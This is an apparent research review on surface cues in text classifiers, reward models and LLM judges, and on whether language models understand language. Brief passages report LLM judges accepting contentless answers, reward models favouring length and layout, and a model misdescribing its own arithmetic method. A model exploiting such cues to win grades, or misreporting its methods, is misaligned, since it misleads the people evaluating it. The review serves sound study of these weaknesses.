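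A small number of training examples can make a reward model prefer lists. The researchers removed every pair containing a list from a collection of at most 71,600 pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in layout and the one with the list was preferred. The model chose lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. These pairs probably have such a large effect because the list is the only difference that can explain the label, whereas the answers in an ordinary pair differ in hundreds of ways.

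The preference sometimes remained after the examples were removed. A reward model trained without any bold text still chose it in 57.5% of 200 pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias, but it is only about two standard errors above 50%. If the preference is real, it presumably came from the language model they started with.

The problem extends beyond layout. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some LLM judges, including commercial ones, have marked answers with no content as correct.

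### Rewording both answers

A reward model that judges content should not change which of two answers it prefers when both are reworded. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test on which the best reward models scored 95% or more. One question asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one names three kinds of animal. The paraphrased version asks for species that inhabit the sea, and the answers are reworded to match. Other changes put spaces around punctuation marks, added typing errors or surrounded the texts with quotation marks. Both answers received the same change, so although quotation marks might reasonably lower an answer's score, they should not affect which answer is better.

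In the maths questions in RewardBench, every correct answer gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer", so a program that only looked for the box would have got every pair right. In one example, triangle ABC has its corners on a circle, AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. Angle C is therefore 90°, which makes angle B 76°. The correct answer had 76 in a box, and the wrong one had 90 under the heading.

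When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the box would have got every swapped pair wrong, so this one must have used the content for most pairs. But its choice depended on the layout in at least 22 of every 100 pairs, which the original score did not show.

All ten reward models tested lost accuracy when the wording or layout changed, whatever their size. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that scored highest on the original test lost first place after 18 of the 28 kinds of change. The original test may therefore overstate how good reward models are and rank them in the wrong order.

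Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The training minimises

(R(y) − s)² + 10 · (R(y) − R(y′))²

where s is the score people gave the answer y, and y′ is its paraphrase. If the model scores an answer correctly but scores the paraphrase half a point lower, the second term adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the loss. The table compares this model with one trained only on the first term.

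| Part of the test | Ordinary model: accuracy | Drop after paraphrasing | Drop after other changes | New model: accuracy | Drop after paraphrasing | Drop after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 | 90.5% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 | 66.4% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 78.9% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 | 84.9% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

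Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points. Some of this drop may have occurred because the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, didn't always preserve the meaning. But the net drop understates how often the model changed its choice, since it will have switched from wrong to right on some pairs.

The new model was less sensitive than the old one to most changes. But even though it had been trained on paraphrases, they lowered its accuracy almost as much as the old model's on the harder chat questions, and slightly more on maths and code. A smaller drop can also be a side effect of lower accuracy, because a model that is only guessing has no accuracy above chance to lose. That can't fully explain the smaller drops here, since the new model was more accurate on the changed texts in every part except safety. When the researchers used each model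 to pick the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge tended to favour the new model's picks, and a stricter control for length did not change this.

### Cues in a newer test of reward models

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for similar artefacts in RewardBench2, a newer benchmark. They ran UNMASK on each of its six parts but stopped after the statistical test.

In the part called Focus, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or layout, and all ten were associated with rejection. The odds ratio for rejection was 6.39 for answers of more than 300 words and 6.11 for answers with more than three bullet points. Of the answers over 300 words, 82% were rejected. Combined with the odds ratio, this implies that about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected.

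Ravuru and Srivastava describe this as recovering known biases of reward models, but the known bias is in the opposite direction. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models favour long answers, and a model with that bias would do badly on Focus. Focus could therefore help to expose the bias, but it would also score a model too highly if the model had learned to prefer short answers regardless of content.

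In the part on factual accuracy, 47% of answers with section headings were preferred, compared with about 24% of those without, an odds ratio of 2.83. A rule that accepted every answer with headings would still be wrong more often than right. In the maths part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the safety part, words such as "sorry" were strong signs of a preferred answer, but a refusal is often the right response there, so the apology partly reflects the content.

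In the part of RewardBench2 on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this part may contain no surface cues, or only ones that their patterns can't express. They did not test a reward model on any part of the benchmark, so their results show which cues it contains, but not whether any model uses them.

### When length is fair evidence

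Length and layout sometimes correlate with quality. Cahill and colleagues point out that people who write well also tend to write more in a timed exam, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. Both points are reasonable when writers are not trying to please the grader. But a student who knows that length counts can add words without adding arguments, and training on a reward model that favors length pushes a language model to do the same.

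One way to control for length is to balance the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. A second method adds pairs in which the preferred answer addresses the question asked and the rejected answer addresses a different question.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | Correlation with length | Stack: accuracy | Correlation with length | RLCD: accuracy | Correlation with length |
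|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced pairs | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| With answers to other questions | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing the training data by length left the WebGPT reward model little better than guessing. Before balancing, the model may have learned almost nothing except length, but balancing also shrinks the training set and removes any real relationship between length and quality. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between length and reward, so reward models can come to favour longer answers even when the training data doesn't favour them on average.

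The second method weakened the link with length without lowering accuracy. To score well on the added pairs, a model has to check whether the answer fits the question. These pairs may also weaken the link with length directly, because their preferred answers come from the originally rejected ones, which tend to be shorter, and their off-topic answers come from the originally preferred ones.

Better control of length did not always produce better answers. After training with the balanced Stack reward model, the language model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them to the longer ones 57% of the time. Training with the balanced RLCD model also shortened the answers, but the judges preferred them only 44% of the time.

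## What the cases share, where they differ, and what each test can show

Answer length is reasonable evidence of quality in some settings and misleading in others. The same is true of other cues, and the evidence that a model used them also varies. The table compares twelve cues.

| Cue | How it entered the data | How researchers found it | Did the model depend on it? | Is it evidence of the thing measured? |
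|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks in tweets | Writers use them for emphasis | People rated edited tweets | Yes, VADER has a rule for them | Yes, of how strong a feeling is |
| Emoticons in tweets | Writers add them to show their mood | Researchers used them as labels | Accuracy fell without them, but the labels had changed too | Usually |
| Question marks in film reviews | Disappointed reviewers ask rhetorical questions | Word counts | Not tested in the trained classifiers | Rarely |
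| "Horror" in film reviews | Reviewers' tastes | Weights of simple classifiers | Yes in simple classifiers, not tested in BERT | No |
| "Nobody" and other negations in inference data | Workers wrote false sentences to order | Word counts and hypothesis-only classifiers | Partly, in BERT and RoBERTa | Only together with the premise |
| Words shared by two sentences | Workers reused words from the premise | A test set where the rule fails | Yes, heavily in BERT | Weakly |
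| "Gay" in online comments | Too few harmless comments contained it | High scores for harmless sentences | Yes, swapping the word changed the label | No |
| African American English | Annotators probably misjudged harmless tweets | Correlation between dialect and label | Probably, since false alarms were five times as common | No |
| Full stop at the end of ChatGPT's texts | Human texts more often ended in a space | Inspection of a probe's features | The probe responded to it, but nobody measured how much it mattered | Hardly |
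| "Banana" at the end of a prompt | Researchers inserted it at random | They knew it was there | Yes in several probes, with no sign of it in the model | No |
| Length of an answer | People slightly preferred longer answers | Correlation with the reward | Yes, training on the reward lengthened answers | Sometimes |
| Commas inside language models | The model stores sentiment there | Swapped and averaged activations | Yes, on what it stores there | The stored sentiment is, the comma isn't |

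Exclamation marks and emoticons help express sentiment, and human readers use them to judge it, so a classifier that ignored them would lose evidence. The mistake is to treat such a mark as always positive or always negative, as the 14-item list of 2002 did when it counted every exclamation mark as negative.

The final full stops and the workers' negations are by-products of how people built the datasets, and a team with different instructions would have produced different patterns. Question marks and "horror" are harder to classify because they reflect the habits of reviewers writing for other readers. Their link to the verdict may well hold on another website, but they still aren't part of the verdict itself.

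When a model stores sentiment at a comma, the comma itself isn't a cue for the label. The model would still rely on the stored information if positive and negative sentences contained equally many commas. The same punctuation mark can belong to either group. The full stop at the end of a ChatGPT text was a cue to the text's origin, and the full stop after "John loves parties" was where a model stored information about John.

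Eisenstein separates two questions about a cue X. The first is whether the probability of the label, P(Y | X), varies with the cue. The second is whether the label would change if someone changed only the cue, an intervention written do(X := x). In the Wikipedia comments, the label's probability varies with "gay", but changing the word would not change the label, so the cue is an artefact. For "great" in a film review, the answer to both questions is yes. In a perfectly balanced set of sentences, the label's probability does not vary with "isn't", but changing the word would reverse the label, so word counts would miss its effect.

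Eisenstein also points out that it is often unclear whether the text determines the label or the label determines the text, which affects the remedy. The workers who wrote inference data received the label first, and a sentence beginning with "Nobody" usually contradicts its premise, so relabelling the pairs would change little. The annotators of tweets read the text first, so if they misjudged a dialect, the labels are wrong and need replacing.

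### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The tests below are ordered by how much a failure shows about what a model relies on. A dataset passes the partial-input test if a model trained on only part of each input scores near chance.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out texts | The classifier works on texts from the same source | It learned little that carries over even within that source |
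| Partial-input baseline | This baseline found no useful cue in that part of the input | The data gives away some answers, whether or not the full model uses this |
| Data from another source | The classifier doesn't rely mainly on quirks of the first source | Something it relied on has changed: a cue, the vocabulary or the labelling standard |
| Edits that keep or reverse the meaning | Predictions follow the meaning for the edits tried | The classifier reacted to an irrelevant change or missed a relevant one |
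| Ablation or swapping of activations | The answer doesn't need that component, or another one took over | The answer depends on whatever the intervention changed |

Neither a held-out test nor a hypothesis-only baseline can show which features a trained classifier uses. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well on held-out texts as on training texts, and a hypothesis-only baseline misses cues that depend on both sentences, such as shared words.

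Testing a classifier on text from a new source comes closer to showing that it relies on surface patterns, but accuracy can drop for other reasons. Unfamiliar vocabulary, for example, may explain much of the drop that Read found between film reviews and news articles. Geva and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a new worker's questions were simply harder by adding some of them to the training set.

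Changing only the cue in a text can show whether that cue affects how the classifier labels the text. If a classifier calls "Some people are straight" harmless and "Some people are gay" toxic, the word made the difference. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the cue. Even if 100 edited texts produce no failures, the true failure rate for that cue could still be 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test shows almost nothing about cues that nobody varied. For example, BERT passed UNMASK's test on "superb" and similar words but may still rely on "horror".

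If a classifier mislabels a text after an edit reverses its meaning, that doesn't by itself show that it relies on a shortcut, because it may have handled a phrase such as "supposed to be fantastic" incorrectly.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) combined edits to the text with an examination of the model's internals. The researchers turned IMDb reviews into templates and inserted chosen actors' names, so that a name could predict whether a review was positive or negative. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), GPT-2 classified the reviews reliably, but some attention heads used the name to steer the classification before the model had processed the whole review. Replacing the name with one linked to the opposite label often reversed the classification. Queloz and Beckmann take this as a warning that a successful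 model may rely on shortcuts. The warning is fair, but because the researchers planted the names, the study doesn't show that classifiers trained on ordinary reviews rely on actors' names.

Ablation can mislead in both directions. A fall in accuracy may come from general damage, which is why Khan and colleagues needed a random control that disturbed the activations equally. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the model never used the removed part, because another part may have compensated. In an example that Queloz and Beckmann cite, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence by naming Mary as the person who gets a drink from John. When researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy her name into the answer, heads in later layers compensate. Queloz and Beckmann also describe twenty searches of GPT-2 for a small set of connections sufficient for a task. The searches, which penalized reusing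 connections, found several sets with little overlap.

Finding a crude component in a model doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut either. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the sum at roughly 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. A component that responds to "not" could likewise be part of a correct reading of "not good". To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need texts where the cue suggests the wrong label and the model predicts that label.

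### Understanding as reliable behaviour

People can't inspect one another's brains, so they judge understanding by what others can do. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) lists three signs that someone has a compact mental model of a subject: they can explain its underlying principles concisely, predict new data accurately, and solve hard problems they haven't seen before. On a stricter behavioural view, a program that does all this reliably across varied tests understands the subject, whether or not it has such a model.

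Recent results have strengthened this view. Annotation artefacts help a model because they reveal answers that people have already written down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. Annotation artefacts could not have revealed that answer, because nobody had found it yet.

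The classic objection to the behavioural definition is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which imitates intelligence by looking up every response in an enormous table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares it with the sceptics' picture of language models. The machine is a problem for the definition but hardly a practical worry, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no real program could store a response to each.

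A more realistic worry is that a program's rules work on the tests and fail elsewhere. Someone who holds the behavioural view can answer that the tests should be more varied, but it is hard to say how varied they need to be. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. A benchmark score of 95% isn't enough to decide whether to trust the answer, so the doctor might check the model's record on similar cases. But which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor was asking the model to identify.

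### Understanding as the right internal mechanism

Queloz and Beckmann argue that trusting a model on a new case requires something that persists from one case to the next, and they look for it inside the model. They hold that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry". Its internal states must reflect the relationships that matter to the task, the case must activate those states correctly, and the states must control the answer.

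In their main example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer to features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't name, rather than to words that often appear together. The symptoms in the prompt activated these features, which then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a biliary disorder.

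On this view, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. A small model trained on Manhattan taxi routes produced output that sometimes implied streets that can't exist, and the researchers who tested it concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in its activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on unfamiliar trips. BERT's failures on HANS may be similar, since it could apparently tell subjects from objects but didn't use that distinction to judge inferences. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, however, the taxi model didn't understand the trips it got wrong, because it didn't apply the map correctly.

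The account has two weak points. First, most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, and nobody can fully reverse-engineer a large one. Queloz and Beckmann reply that studying one type of task at a time may be enough. Second, somebody has to decide which relationships matter to the task before calling a mechanism sound. This takes the same knowledge of the subject that Eisenstein considers necessary for calling a correlation spurious.

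Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. On this account, a system understands a subject better when its internal model captures more compactly how things in the subject depend on one another, and when it predicts well under a wider range of conditions. This avoids a yes-or-no verdict on a classifier that relies partly on meaning and partly on surface cues.

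### Understanding as a link to the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions E with the communicative intents I that they can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents are about something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" The training data of a system trained only to predict text contains expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller argue that the system can't learn the relation, however much text it receives.

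Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to predict how castaway B replies to castaway A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a rope or a coconut, can only reuse an old reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" When A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar question.

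Bender and Koller cite the studies of shared words and of "not" as cases where systems only appeared to reason, but their argument doesn't depend on them. By their definition, a classifier that used no shortcuts would still lack meaning if it had learned from text alone, and better answers wouldn't refute that definition. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a text-trained system would fail a sensitive enough test. But this doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because many chatbots also learn from images and from people's ratings.

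That limits the argument's scope. A sentiment classifier learns from star ratings as well as text, and a rating is direct evidence of what the reviewer thought of the film. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Such a model has at least some information that the octopus lacked.

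Others dispute that meaning requires this kind of contact. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts people learn without perceiving the thing itself. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker has to establish it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's texts may be able to refer to him through the same history.

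A word's history can help show that a model's use of the word refers to something, but it is weaker evidence that the model understands the word. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even a program that only copies long passages can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare, through a causal chain leading back to the poet. Few people would say that this program understands the name. Piantadosi and Hill's reply is more relevant to understanding, because it makes meaning depend on how a model's internal states relate to one another. Researchers can study those relations, so the reply leads back to the view that the internal mechanism is what matters. The field remains divided. In a 2022 survey that the textbook cites, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial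 sense.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Teachers often check understanding by asking for an explanation. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works for language models. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. Asked to complete such a poem, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it said the two words don't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

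Their argument begins with exams. No exam can cover every question about a concept, but exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F_h,

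f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways outside F_h, it may answer every question in S correctly and still get others wrong. Ordinary held-out accuracy keeps its narrower guarantee, as Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind.

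The researchers used a definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The table shows how often the models then misapplied a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
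| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first task, the paper doubles the share of wrong answers so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look worse. The objection is reasonable for the first task, but the post halves all three rates, although the paper doubled only that one. The models also differed widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the production tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

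The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline, since students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o stated correctly that two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third, then chose 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although 4 + 2 is less than 7. This reply is convincing for triangles but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify 40 responses from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" and experts supplied the labels. People who understand a bias could well disagree about such texts.

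The claim that no human would show this pattern is also too strong. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people with certain clinical profiles can identify what someone else believes but fail to use this to predict behaviour. Exams can still be valid for most people if such gaps are uncommon.

A definition may have been too easy a keystone. The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that when models also had to classify four examples correctly, the share of concepts counted as understood rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which the researchers call a modest gain. But the standard for "understood" was success on ten further questions. If that means all ten, a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet the standard only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so low scores on this measure would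 be compatible with fairly good performance.

In another experiment, models produced an example of a concept and later judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But reasoning didn't help on every task. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, failed 36%. All these models are now old.

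*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a similar gap on strategy tasks about competing firms. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. For the newer GPT-5-mini, both rates were 25.9% in one condition, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. Yet its results for that condition still list a gap of 14.8%. The model probably described the right strategy on some tasks and carried it out on others, so equal rates don't mean that its descriptions guided its actions.

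Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "potemkin" because it implies a façade with nothing behind it, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it lacked a mechanism for writing rhymes or had one and failed to use it. This seems right, but in either case the user gets a poem that doesn't rhyme.

For text classifiers, these results mean that a model's explanation of its method can't replace testing it with edits. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but its activations showed a different method. An LLM judge could similarly say that length shouldn't affect a grade and still favour the longer answer.

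### The reply that people use shortcuts too

People also judge texts by their surface. Annotators seem to have marked harmless tweets as offensive because of dialect, and chatbot users tend to prefer answers with more bold text. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) likens the reasoning of language models to the "fast thinking" that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. Since people use shortcuts and still understand language, using shortcuts does not rule out understanding.

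This is a good reply to the argument that a model understands nothing because it uses a shortcut, but it doesn't excuse a classifier that keeps following a cue when the meaning of the text points the other way. Testing people on such texts shows whether they make the same mistake. On HANS, paid workers made many mistakes, but unlike BERT they did about equally well whether the shared-words rule was right or wrong, so they weren't following it. GPT-4o later scored above the workers' average, so that difference between people and models did not last.

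*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) proposes another difference. A skilled doctor who can diagnose a disease but not treat it recognizes that limit and refers the patient to someone else, whereas a language model may give no sign that it has reached its limits. But people can also misjudge their limits. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which people felt confident they understood a familiar mechanism until they had to explain it.

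Queloz and Beckmann compare language models with people. In people, the abilities to explain, apply and correct something usually go together, so a teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problems at all. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support these abilities, so one shortcut or one good performance is weaker evidence about the model's general competence than it would be for a person. The size of this difference is uncertain because neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Sosea and Caragea report human scores on the same items.
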